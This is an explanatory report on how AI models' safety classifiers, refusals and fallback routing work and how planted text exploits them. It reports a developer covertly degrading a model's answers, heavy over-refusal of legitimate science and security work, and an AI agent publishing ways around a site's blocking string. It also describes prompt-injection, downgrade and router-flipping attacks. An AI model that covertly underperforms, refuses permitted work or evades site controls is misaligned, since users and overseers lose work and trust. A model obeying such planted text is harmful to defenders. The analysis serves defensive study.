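Fable 5 originally treated one group of requests differently. If a classifier detected work on leading AI models, such as designing the systems that train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer worse without the user knowing. Anthropic has since removed the system card paragraph that disclosed this, but Willison (2026) quotes it. The possible methods included changing the user's prompt, using *steering vectors* (numerical adjustments to the model's internal activity while it writes) and fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters.

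Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to the same paragraph, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company said it worried that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who had weaker safeguards.

Researchers found the paragraph within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) collected objections from people who disagree about much else in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance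 of power.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Its explanation for hiding the safeguard, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that people can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests.

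This argument has some merit. The laboratory attackers who tuned text against a model without access to its internals relied on learning which attempts had worked, and a visible fallback gives the same kind of feedback to anyone seeking a bypass. Anthropic also warned that the visible version might flag more harmless requests while the company refined the classifiers.

But a hidden limit makes the claim of few false positives very hard to check. A user who sees a fallback on "hello" can file a complaint. If the answer is quietly weakened instead, the user may conclude that the model is bad at the task or that their own idea doesn't work, and a researcher could then publish the wrong result. Understanding AI quotes Lambert as saying that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned."

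Critics still disagreed about the restriction itself once it was visible. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says it is legitimate for Anthropic to want to keep rivals from using its best model, whether for safety or competition, but objects to the secrecy. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic has since also used billing to discourage probing. Its developer documentation says it bills for biology, AI-development and reasoning-extraction refusals, even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It does not bill for cyber refusals that come before any output. Anthropic chose the billed categories because it measures few false positives in them, but a harmless user whose request is wrongly refused in one of them still pays.

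### Which model did the evaluators test?

Visible fallbacks caused trouble for organizations that test models independently, because some of the answers they used to measure Fable 5's capabilities came from Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports how several of these organizations dealt with this.

Artificial Analysis, which had access before the launch, recorded fallbacks to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. It counted the Opus answers as Fable's. Fable 5 still ranked first with a score of 64.9, but that score includes both models' answers.

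Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure:

| Test | With Opus 4.8 answers | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The overall score barely changed, but the science score fell sharply. Anthropic's average of less than 5% of sessions can likewise hide a very large effect on one profession. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

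On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the system sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through one. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8. Those were different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the switch.

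Testers can now separate the cases more easily. UK AISI's evaluation software lets them name fallback models for Fable 5 or leave them out, and it records a classifier's refusal along with the policy area, if the classifier gives one. Someone choosing a model for their own work would want both scores, because the score without fallbacks shows what Fable 5 can do on the tasks it accepts, while the score with fallbacks is closer to what a customer gets. Either score can change without a new model, since Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

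### Planted text can cause a downgrade

Routing could also help a defender whose AI scanner meets trigger text, because a second model may read the file and identify the malware.

Whether there is a fallback at all depends on how the defender reaches Claude. In the apps and Claude Code, automatic switching is on unless the user turns it off, in which case the conversation pauses. Malware scanners usually use an API, where Anthropic's default is a refusal:

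| How the request reaches Claude | Default result of a flag | How to get a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps and Claude Code | Another Claude model answers | Already on |
| Claude API | Refusal | Turn on automatic fallback, or retry from the developer's own program |
| Batch jobs on the Claude API | Refusal, marked as succeeded | Resubmit the refused items to another model |
| Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models | Refusal | Retry from the developer's own program |
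| Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Claude API | Refusal | Retry from the developer's own program |

The last two rows matter because many companies buy models through a cloud provider or use a small, cheap model to scan large numbers of files. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns Bedrock customers that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models.

Even when developers set up a fallback, it may not cover every request. The setting doesn't apply to calls that a tool makes to another model while it runs, so an agent that delegates part of a job may get a refusal there. If the fallback model has reached its usage limit, the system returns the original refusal. A large number of flagged files could therefore use up that limit just when a security team needs the fallback.

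The second model reads the same trigger text. Anthropic has put classifiers for harmful chemistry and biology on all its recent leading models, so a planted request for a biological weapon might stop Opus as well as Fable. The JFrog test, in which every Claude setup blocked the file, is consistent with this. Opus is more likely to answer if the planted text is about hacking, because Anthropic set stricter limits on hacking help for Fable than for Opus 4.8.

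Even if the second model answers, the attacker has still caused a weaker model to analyze the file. Security engineers call a similar technique a *downgrade attack*, in which an attacker makes two computers fall back on an older, less secure way of communicating. How much the weaker model helps the malware author depends on the file. Opus 4.8 can probably explain a crude credential stealer as well as Fable 5 can, but it might miss something in a well-disguised program. None of the tests described so far measured how many malicious files a scanner misses because of a fallback.

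The downgrade can continue after the turn that triggered it. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the planted text may then trigger another fallback. On the API, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the second model for about an hour. Replies to those requests name the model that wrote them but include no handover marker, because no model refused on that turn. A program that reads only the text of the answers would not notice the downgrade. The fallback applies to one conversation, so a poisoned file in one scan does not downgrade a company's other scans.

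Planted text can also cost the victim money. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so if planted text about biology gets a 100,000-token file refused, the victim pays about $1 for the refusal, plus the charge for the fallback model. That is a trivial amount for one file, but it matters more for a service that scans a public registry all day.

### How easily a router changes its mind

A classifier can route requests well only if it responds to their purpose, not just their vocabulary. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, studied a similar problem in routers that save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The routers they tested often responded to a request's subject instead of its difficulty. Their main router, for example, sent simple arithmetic to GPT-4o, the expensive model, even though the cheap one could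 do it equally well.

They then added a few words about mathematics or coding to requests on other subjects, such as creative writing and role-play. The *flipping rate*, the share of requests sent to a different model as a result, averaged 98%.

The 98% result shows that a router can perform well on average and still be very easy to steer. It can't be used to estimate how often planted text would downgrade Fable, because Anthropic's classifiers are newer and serve a different purpose. The "What is protein?" fallback suggests that Fable 5's first biology classifier also relied heavily on subject matter.

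Kassem and colleagues' results with harmful prompts cast more doubt on routing to a weaker model. Their main router sent between 84% and 98% of 50 harmful requests to the cheap model, Mistral 7B, depending on whether and how they had disguised the requests. Mistral complied with all the attacks. GPT-4o refused the undisguised requests and those with strings of optimized characters, but complied with 60% of those reworded to be persuasive. A commercial router on Bedrock that chose between two Claude models sent 90% of the undisguised harmful requests to the smaller one.

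In these systems the cheap model was worse at both refusing and doing the work. Safety routing only makes sense if the second model lacks the dangerous ability or has good enough safeguards of its own. Anthropic accordingly limits the choice of second model. Its *Fallback credit*, for example, lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the only permitted fallbacks for Fable 5.1. A developer who writes their own retry could still send the refused request to another company's model with few safeguards, and Anthropic could not stop it.

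### Routing, refusing or waiting

For a given set of flagged requests, the benefit of an answer can be written as:

net benefit = (harmless requests × benefit of each answer) − (harmful requests × harm of each answer)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. A harmless user gets 10 units of value from the strong model's answer and 8 from the weaker model's. For a harmful user, the strong model enables 1,000 units of harm and the weaker model enables 50.

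| Response to flagged requests | Benefit to harmless users | Harm enabled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route to the weaker model | 7,920 | 500 | 7,420 |
| Answer with the strong model | 9,900 | 10,000 | −100 |

Routing is by far the best choice here because the weaker model is nearly as useful to honest people and far less useful to dangerous ones. If the weaker model could enable 800 units of harm, routing would be slightly worse than refusing. This is a good reason for Opus to keep its own classifiers for biological weapons, where even a weaker model's help might be too dangerous. If the two models were equally dangerous at a task, rerouting it would only give users a worse answer. The exploit demonstration behind the export controls was such a case, because much weaker models could produce it too.

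The calculation leaves out the harm from errors the user can't see. Anthropic argues that a reply from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal, and for someone with a question about lab results it surely is. But a malware analyst may prefer a refusal to an overconfident report that a file is safe. A label naming the model reduces this danger for people who read it. Automated systems need to check the model's name before acting on its verdict, which is more work than many developers will expect from a feature meant to handle refusals for them.

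Routing also makes false positives less of a problem for the developer. A company that had to refuse every biology question outright would face far more complaints, and would probably narrow its classifier sooner or delay the model. Anthropic says the broad classifier allowed it to release Fable 5 in June rather than later.

Whether routing serves safety depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. If it would have released Fable 5 anyway and refused every flagged request, routing gave harmless users more help but made the release slightly less safe. If it would have released the model without the new safeguards, routing withheld a great deal of hacking ability from anyone who couldn't bypass them. But Anthropic says the real alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Compared with that, routing made a more dangerous model available earlier, behind classifiers that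 AISI had partly bypassed within days.

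## Can induced refusals protect people?

If anyone can make a model refuse by planting text, the people it is being used against can do so too. For example, a website owner could plant text that makes a malicious AI agent stop. The owner has to recognize an agent to block it, but planted text works even if the owner doesn't know which visitors are agents or who operates them.

### Halting a malicious web agent

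Lee and Park (2025), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent*, tested this idea on mock websites. They gave agents three malicious tasks: collecting people's personal details, writing divisive replies to political news, and looking for security holes. Most of the requests disguised their purpose, and without a defence the agents almost never refused. The researchers then added text to the websites, invisible to human visitors, that described the agent's task as unauthorized, in effect supplying the information that the attacker had left out.

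AutoGuard, an automated method, generated the text. One language model drafted it, an agent visited the page, and another model judged whether the agent had refused. After two failures the first model revised the text, and after three successes it moved on to the next request. The finished text stopped GPT-4o in 89% of attempts to collect personal details, compared with 6% for a handwritten legal warning. GPT-5 was less consistent, stopping in 94% of attempts to find security holes but only 14% of attempts to write divisive replies.

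The study has since been expanded into a benchmark, KILLBENCH, which adds newer models and five more kinds of task: bias, harassment, misinformation, cybercrime and other illegal activity. Each agent encounters the planted text on the second page it visits. A halt counts only if the agent refuses when it first sees the text or at the next step, and then does nothing more towards the task. The same text has to work for every task and model, since a website owner can't know which model will visit or what task it will have.

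The table shows the share of runs in which each text halted the agent. The second figure in each cell is for agents already told to ignore stop signals.

| Model | Fake system message | Legal notice | AutoGuard's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 85% → 6% | 26% → 4% | 71% → 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% → 14% | 54% → 13% | 63% → 13% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43% → 4% | 14% → 5% | 46% → 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20% → under 1% | 3% → under 1% | 22% → 1% |

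GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests before it reached the planted text, and the fake system message stopped 97% of the remaining runs. That is a strong result for a defence that takes almost no effort to add, but it depends on the attacker not knowing about the text, as the original study assumed. If many websites adopted the defence, attackers would soon find out and prepare their agents.

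For some models, AutoGuard's text also worked less well on the more harmful tasks. The published figures imply that it promptly halted Qwen in about 74% of runs on the original three tasks, which the researchers consider less toxic, but in only 12% of runs on the five added tasks. About two thirds of the runs on the added tasks continued to the end.

A fourth text, a string of characters optimized against one small model, halted only 14% of that model's runs on the kinds of task used to tune it. It halted at most 3% of runs when the researchers changed either the tasks or the model. Attacks tuned on one chatbot usually failed on other models too. The problem is worse for a defender, who doesn't know which model the attacker has chosen.

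### How much depends on safety training

Not all of these halts are safety refusals. The fake system message is a prompt injection, an order to stop that is falsely presented as coming from the platform running the agent. AutoGuard's text also consists largely of commands presented as binding policy. To see how much safety training mattered, Lee and Park tested the same texts on an "uncensored" Qwen model. It still halted in 36% of runs with the fake system message and 39% with AutoGuard's text. With the legal notice, it halted in 0.16% of runs, compared with 14% for the ordinary Qwen.

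The comparison is imperfect because the two Qwen models are different versions, but it suggests that the two strongest texts work mainly because models follow instructions that appear to come from an authority. Similarly, Steinberg and Gal's simulated robot stopped for fake warnings about as often after they removed its model's safety training. The legal notice also told AI models to leave but did not pose as part of the system, and it seems to work only on models with safety training.

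To protect honest users, developers have to make models less responsive to this kind of text. ChatGPT agent, a commercial web-browsing product, already had such protection when the first study tested it. When the requests were openly malicious, the planted text stopped it in 40%, 20% and 10% of attempts, with ten attempts per job. In some cases it identified the text as a prompt injection, paused and asked the user whether to continue. This is sensible when the user is honest and a stranger planted the text, but a malicious user can tell it to continue.

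Defenders of computer networks face the same problem. Since late 2024, researchers have built decoy systems containing text that makes an attacking agent reveal or sabotage itself. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that these decoys rely on prompt injection, which developers increasingly train models to resist. Attackers can also prepare their agents to recognize decoys. One hacking agent correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

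### Keeping AI away from code and web pages

Some companies want to stop AI models from explaining how their software works, because a competitor could use the explanation to copy it. *Acoda* tries to make models refuse by adding risky-looking fragments that never run, along with alarming names and comments. In its preliminary test, two small models refused less than half the time. The fragment used in that test included a comment with an instruction not to analyze the code, so some of the refusals may have been due to prompt injection.

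The full system combined three techniques per program and kept the combinations that worked best against three small models. On a set of 100 programs, two of these models refused 70% and 84% of the time. The third, CodeGemma, never refused, which the researchers attribute to weak safety training. GPT-4o, which they had not used to choose the combinations, refused more than 40% of the time. The modified programs ran as fast as the originals but were about twice as long.

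A competitor could get around this protection by using a model like CodeGemma or by cleaning up the code first. In one example, a version of DeepSeek-R1 identified the fake security flaw as irrelevant and removed it without any help.

Malware authors could use the same technique, and the Hades packages already contained text with much the same purpose, so it is a risky choice for honest developers. If security teams follow Zscaler's advice and escalate every file that a scanner refuses to analyze, they will keep sending code protected this way to the same queue as malware. The technique could also make AI coding tools less useful to the company's own programmers.

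Tired of spam written by language models, the blogger Aphyr put Anthropic's test string on every page of the blog to keep Claude away, and showed that Claude would pause a chat when asked about such a page. Claude often read a stored copy instead of the live page, so Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to work everywhere. The string also had no effect in some parts of a page.

Aphyr's post doesn't report whether the spam decreased, and I doubt it fell by much. The string had no known effect on other companies' models, and it couldn't stop a Claude-based program that posted comments without reading the page. It did prevent ordinary readers from using Claude to summarize a post.

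The protection failed in two ways that commenters on the post had foreseen. One predicted that Anthropic would remove the string from its documentation and limit where it worked, and according to Frichette, Anthropic had disabled it by May 2026. Another feared that somebody would release a tool to filter the string out, and the operator of the Wikipedia agent had started filtering it in March.

Such a workaround can spread quickly. TomWikiAssist's blog describes submitting a similar filter, on by default for all users, to the project that maintains the agent's software. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent also posted ways around the string on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

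Wikipedia's editors could keep the agent out of articles without the string by blocking its account. The Wikipedian reports that when the agent returned to its talk page and the string failed, editors also removed its permission to edit that page. Those measures kept working after the operator had changed the software.

### Who gets stopped

Planted text stops welcome agents as well as malicious ones. Every text in KILLBENCH also halted agents with harmless tasks. Suppose 1,000 agents visit an online shop, ten of them are malicious, and the text halts 60% of each group. The shop would stop six attackers and 594 customers' agents. A blogger who wants no AI readers may not mind this, but few shops could accept it.

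The balance of benefit to harm probably gets worse over time. Attackers can switch to models that don't refuse or prepare their agents to ignore the text, while ordinary customers have no reason to do either. Developers also have good reason to remove the weakness, because malware authors can use it to stop security scanners. People who rely on the weakness for protection could lose it in any update, without notice.

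The case for letting anyone stop a machine is stronger when a bystander is in physical danger. Factory machines have emergency stop buttons that anyone can press, and requiring a password would make them useless in an emergency. A person in the path of a household robot needs something similar. But a stop button has a known effect, and the person pressing it normally has to be beside the machine. A bystander couldn't count on a model to stop when it hears alarming words, and a saboteur could use a hidden loudspeaker to trigger that reaction without being nearby.

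People can sometimes protect themselves without making a model refuse. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes software that looks for words in a post from which a model could infer the writer's personal attributes, then rewrites the post before publication. If the rewriting removes those clues, the protection doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. However, the writer has to publish something slightly different from what they wrote.

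### Would an official stop signal work better?

Developers could agree on a documented signal that websites can use to tell agents to leave. Websites already have a similar tool in robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may read which pages. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have agreed to support a new signal in that file for opting out of AI training, according to TechRadar's *‘We believe this is a practical step toward an open web’*. The new signal does not cover agents that act for a user. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* notes that websites have no opt-out directive for those agents yet and can only block them.

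A dispute between Amazon and Meta shows the limits of a robots.txt file. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store. A robots.txt file can set rules for all automated visitors, but it can single out one agent only by name. Meta's documentation gave no name for Muse, whose visits look like the customer's own browsing. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* adds that the file can't enforce its rules.

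It is also unclear how much say a website should have over AI agents that visit it. In August, a US appeals court threw out an order that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity, and ruled that the shopper, not the agent's vendor, accesses the site.

Websites can enforce technical blocks, but these also stop agents the sites welcome. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that human-verification checks interrupted Muse at Walmart, one of Meta's retail partners. Zillow has acknowledged that its defences sometimes block agents it permits.

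Lee and Park regard their planted text as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated way to control agents' access. For example, a website could sign its stop signal cryptographically, and the agent's software would check the signature before the model read the page. If the signature was valid, the agent would leave the site and tell its user why. A comment on a Wikipedia talk page would carry no valid signature, so a stranger could not use it to stop someone else's agent.

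But a signature only proves who sent the signal. Malware authors could sign their own packages, and scammers could sign their own websites, to block security scans. The signal should therefore limit what an agent does on a site, such as buying or posting, without preventing a security tool from inspecting it.

Attackers could also write agent software that ignores an authenticated signal or removes it before the model sees it. Such a signal would mainly stop agents whose developers chose to honour it, so it would lose the main attraction of planted text, which can sometimes stop an agent without its operator's agreement. Against a malicious agent, a website would still need restrictions it can enforce itself, such as account permissions and limits on how much data a visitor can collect.

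## What are developers and security teams doing about it?

Security teams can limit the damage from induced refusals without waiting for better models, because much of that damage depends on what a scanner does after a refusal. Cohen, Socket and ESET have published largely similar advice on this. Model developers have put more visible work into reducing false refusals than into addressing the refusals attackers provoke.

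### Building the scanner

Cohen recommends putting the suspicious file in a clearly marked block and telling the model that everything in it is material to analyze, not a request. Google Cloud gives similar advice to companies that scan their own code, since attackers can hide instructions in comments and third-party packages. Labeling the file takes little effort and makes the model less likely to mistake planted text for the user's request. But it may have no effect on a separate safety classifier that scores the whole input, including the label.

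Google Cloud also recommends guard models that block prompt injections before they reach the main model. In a malware scanner, the guard should flag the file and still pass it on, because dropping it would let the planted text prevent the analysis.

Scanner developers can also limit how much planted text reaches the classifier. The trigger text in the Hades packages and the GuardBreaker script was in comments, which a parser (a program that breaks code into its parts) can separate from the working code. The model can then read the code alone while another check covers the comments. An attacker could respond by moving the text into data that the program appears to use. If the scanner split the file into pieces and started a new conversation for each one, the text would block analysis of only the piece that contains it. However, some malware looks malicious only when the pieces are read together.

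Very large files are a problem even without trigger text. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) tested seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts with added comments claiming that the code was safe. Detection fell to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file. For files over 3 MB, it was only 12% to 18%, whatever the comments contained, because a few malicious lines were buried in harmless library code. The study measured how often models wrongly judged code safe, not how often they refused, but it suggests that removing known library code before the scan could help more than any label.

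When the model refuses, Cohen advises treating the refusal as no result and sending the file to a person, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running suspicious programs) or static analysis, which examines code without running it. ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks and that no single language model decide whether code is safe, according to @IT's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026). Companies should also find out what their tool does when its model refuses, ideally by asking the vendor before buying, since the product's reports may not show it.

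Checks that don't need an AI model would have caught Cohen's sample. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which don't need to run anything, yet it started a program when installed. It also unpacked and ran a long scrambled string, and it relied on Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, for no obvious reason. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Help Net Security that some conventional security layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

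Conventional checks have gaps too. Socket reports that in the six bioinformatics packages of the Hades wave, the code that started the malware was in a compiled component, so someone who reviewed only the Python source could have found nothing wrong. Another package contained a program that searched the computer for the malware instead of carrying it, which could defeat a rule that expects the program and the malware to be in the same place. A model might flag such a program as odd even if no rule matches it, so it makes sense to keep both conventional and model-based checks.

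Planted text can also help defenders identify a malicious file. Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable for a model to react to it, and concludes that defenders can always detect it. Attackers also make detection easier by copying each other. Talos found one comment, which told AI tools that a malicious script was harmless, word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. A simple text search would find all of those, but it would miss a reworded version, so "always" seems too optimistic. Some harmless packages, such as tools for testing AI safeguards, also contain alarming text, so finding it is a good reason to inspect a package more closely but doesn't prove the package is malicious.

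### What happens to 10,000 packages

In a hypothetical example, a scanner checks 10,000 packages, of which 100 are malicious, and 40 of those carry trigger text. The model refuses all 40 and catches 90% of the other 60, which leaves 6 undetected. It also refuses 20 harmless packages. Reviewers recognize every malicious package they see.

| What the scanner does after a refusal | Trigger text used? | Malicious packages let through | Packages sent to review |
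|---|---|---|---|
| Fails open | No | 10 | 0 |
| Fails open | Yes | 46 | 0 |
| Fails closed | No | 10 | 20 |
| Fails closed | Yes | 6 | 60 |

If the scanner fails open, trigger text makes it miss more than four times as many malicious packages. If it fails closed, trigger text helps the defenders, because all 40 packages go to a reviewer, whereas the model would have missed 4 of them without the text. Two thirds of the packages in the review queue are malicious, so the queue is worth the reviewers' time.

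An attacker who knows that the scanner fails closed can flood the review queue. Suppose the attacker publishes 2,000 harmless packages with trigger text, and the reviewers can check only 200. The queue now contains 2,060 packages, of which 40, or less than 2%, are malicious. Reviewers who choose packages at random would check about 4 of those 40.

The outcome then depends mostly on what the company does with the unchecked packages. If it releases them to clear the backlog, it lets through about 42 malicious packages, nearly as many as if the scanner had failed open. If it keeps holding them, it keeps the malware out but also blocks about 18 of the 20 legitimate packages the model refused by mistake. Holding is usually the better choice for new software, which can often wait. It is a worse choice during a live intrusion, when, as Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* warns, waiting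 for a person can give the attacker time to finish.

The team could also start with packages flagged by conventional rules instead of checking at random. Suppose the rules flag 36 of the 40 malicious packages and 1% of the 2,020 harmless ones. Reviewers would find 36 malicious packages by checking about 56, leaving time for a random sample of the rest. The attacker could make the decoys trigger the rules too, but that takes more work than pasting in a paragraph about weapons.

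The example probably overstates the current problem. Fetterman reports that the best evasion techniques, which include requests for a clean verdict as well as provoked refusals, worked in about 35% of test runs. If trigger text caused a refusal that often, and the model caught 90% of the malicious packages it read, failing open would let through about 23 malicious packages instead of 46. Real attackers also seem to use the technique much less than 40% of the time. Talos confirmed 84 samples in four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026.

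### What model developers have changed

Anthropic disabled its test string and has since retuned its classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. The retuning reduces refusals of harmless requests, but it may not help with trigger text that openly asks for weapons, because developers still want to catch those requests.

Anthropic sometimes returns a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", with a refusal, which could help scanners detect planted text. Malware alone may trigger a "cyber" refusal. But a "bio" refusal of a program that supposedly formats dates is very hard to explain without planted text, so a scanner could move that file to the front of the review queue. The label would be less informative for a real bioinformatics package like the ones Hades infected, which may contain biological terms anyway.

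Anthropic and OpenAI both let users report mistaken blocks. In a customer email reproduced by Fintable (2026), Anthropic's safeguards team invites approved security users to submit details of a suspected false positive, and promises to review the block and use the feedback to refine its safeguards. OpenAI asks users to send support the exact message, the time, a request number if they have one and a short description of the task. These reports can correct an error that recurs in ordinary work, but the process is too slow to stop an attacker who can write a new passage in a minute.

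A lasting fix would require judging the text in context. Developers could train classifiers on malware that contains a planted weapons request, with a malware report as the correct, permitted answer. They could also rely more on checking the model's output, since a report that a file contains a request for weapons instructions doesn't provide those instructions. An output classifier that reacts to any mention of weapons would still block the report. Checking the output would also offer some protection if a malicious user hid a real request in a file.

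Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe either approach in their guidance for security customers. They discuss blocked defensive work at length, but not the possibility that a third party triggered the block on purpose. Google Cloud does warn about text planted in code, but its examples are hidden instructions to ignore vulnerabilities or leak secrets. None of the three appears to have published how often its current models refuse to analyze malware because of planted weapons text, so customers can't tell from public figures whether Cohen's June results still hold.

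### Trusted access

Developers have put more effort into *trusted access*, in which they vet users and give approved ones a model with fewer refusals in a sensitive field. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and then set out to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI now offers two tiers under the name Daybreak, and Anthropic offers three, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

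| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
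| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized attacks on a company's systems, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids |

To verify applicants' identities, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organizations for their registration number. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is delaying the latter. It reviews Specialized Access with the US government. Even after approval, an administrator often has to assign the access to particular people or projects before it takes effect. OpenAI's reduced refusals are also off until someone turns them on for a request. A team that applies during an incident could easily wait days for access.

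The effect of approval depends on the tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced work such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Blue removed the external cyber filters, but the model itself had also learned to refuse such work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Red, complied with 95.0%. OpenAI chose these requests to show the difference, and most of them are offensive, so the results understate how much Blue helps a malware analyst.

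According to OpenAI, Blue also doesn't reduce refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. A defender with Blue who wants fewer refusals therefore has to use an older model.

None of these tiers is designed to stop planted text. Verification shows that the analyst is legitimate, but the classifier reacts to text the analyst didn't write. Changing the cyber safeguards also doesn't help much when that text is about biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says its programme adjusts only cyber safeguards, and that those for other fields, such as biology, apply in every tier. So an analyst with the highest level of access could still get a refusal for a file with a planted request for a biological weapon. OpenAI also keeps other safeguards in place after approval, but doesn't list them.

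Trusted access does indirectly help analysts spot planted text. Once approved analysts are rarely refused because of the malware itself, any refusals they still get are more likely to be caused by planted text.

To stop the attack, a developer would have to change how the weapons classifiers treat an approved scanner. The developer could relax them for an account whose program can return only a fixed set of verdicts, such as "malicious", "clean" or "unsure". Nobody could extract weapons instructions through such an account. The scanner would lose the model's written explanation, but it could still send suspicious files to a person.

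Many defenders can't get trusted access directly. Anthropic's programme excludes its free plan and covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not the small Haiku models that a company might use to scan files in bulk. Amazon Bedrock customers currently need a special exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules. In October, Anthropic said it takes a more cautious approach to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. The concern is reasonable, but this caution could slow a firm that defends a ministry against the kind of state-backed group that used GuardBreaker.

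Companies that buy a scanner depend on its vendor's access to the models. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in products for customers, but a separate partner programme lets approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product and does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model.

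### Switching to models that refuse less

A security team can avoid these conditions by running an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did during its July incident. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* advises teams to measure their current models' refusal rate before deciding whether to do this. It also describes a hybrid, in which a team keeps a hosted model for most work and adds a gateway that detects refusals and sends the refused prompts to a smaller, unrestricted model the team controls. The hybrid requires little investment at first, but the team has to make sure both models interpret a prompt the same way.

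The hybrid would probably have worked on Cohen's file, which a local Qwen model read to the end. But it also lets an attacker choose which model reads the malware. The attacker could use trigger text to make the hosted model refuse, then use a second passage to get the smaller model to report the file as clean, since a model that refuses less is not necessarily harder to fool.

Attackers can also prepare more easily for open-weight models. An attacker who guesses which one a company uses can download it and revise the malware until the model misses it. Zhang and colleagues' search worked much better on a classifier they could examine than on GPT-4o, which they could only query. Using several models or keeping the choice secret would make this preparation harder.

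Giving an unrestricted model tools adds another danger. According to @IT, ESET warns that attackers could hijack an agent's calls to outside tools, such as programs that unpack compressed malware, to run or spread the malware. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards raise the risk of misuse and of misaligned behaviour by the model. It recommends isolating the work from production systems and the open internet, and reviewing the agent's actions before they take effect. OpenAI also monitors Daybreak users for misuse, but a company that runs its own model has to do this itself, including watching for employees who might use the model to write malware.

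Much of this risk comes from the tools, which a model doesn't need to read a suspicious file. A team could let the second model write a report but not run code, access the network or clear a file on its own. If the hosted model has refused to analyze a file and the second model classifies it as clean, the file should still go through the conventional checks.

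## How did the argument spread, and how was it contested?

In June 2026, a technical report about malicious Python packages set off a public argument over whether AI companies make their models refuse too much. The report gave critics of refusals a vivid example, although nobody had shown that the planted text had hidden malware from a working scanner.

### From a malware report to a public argument

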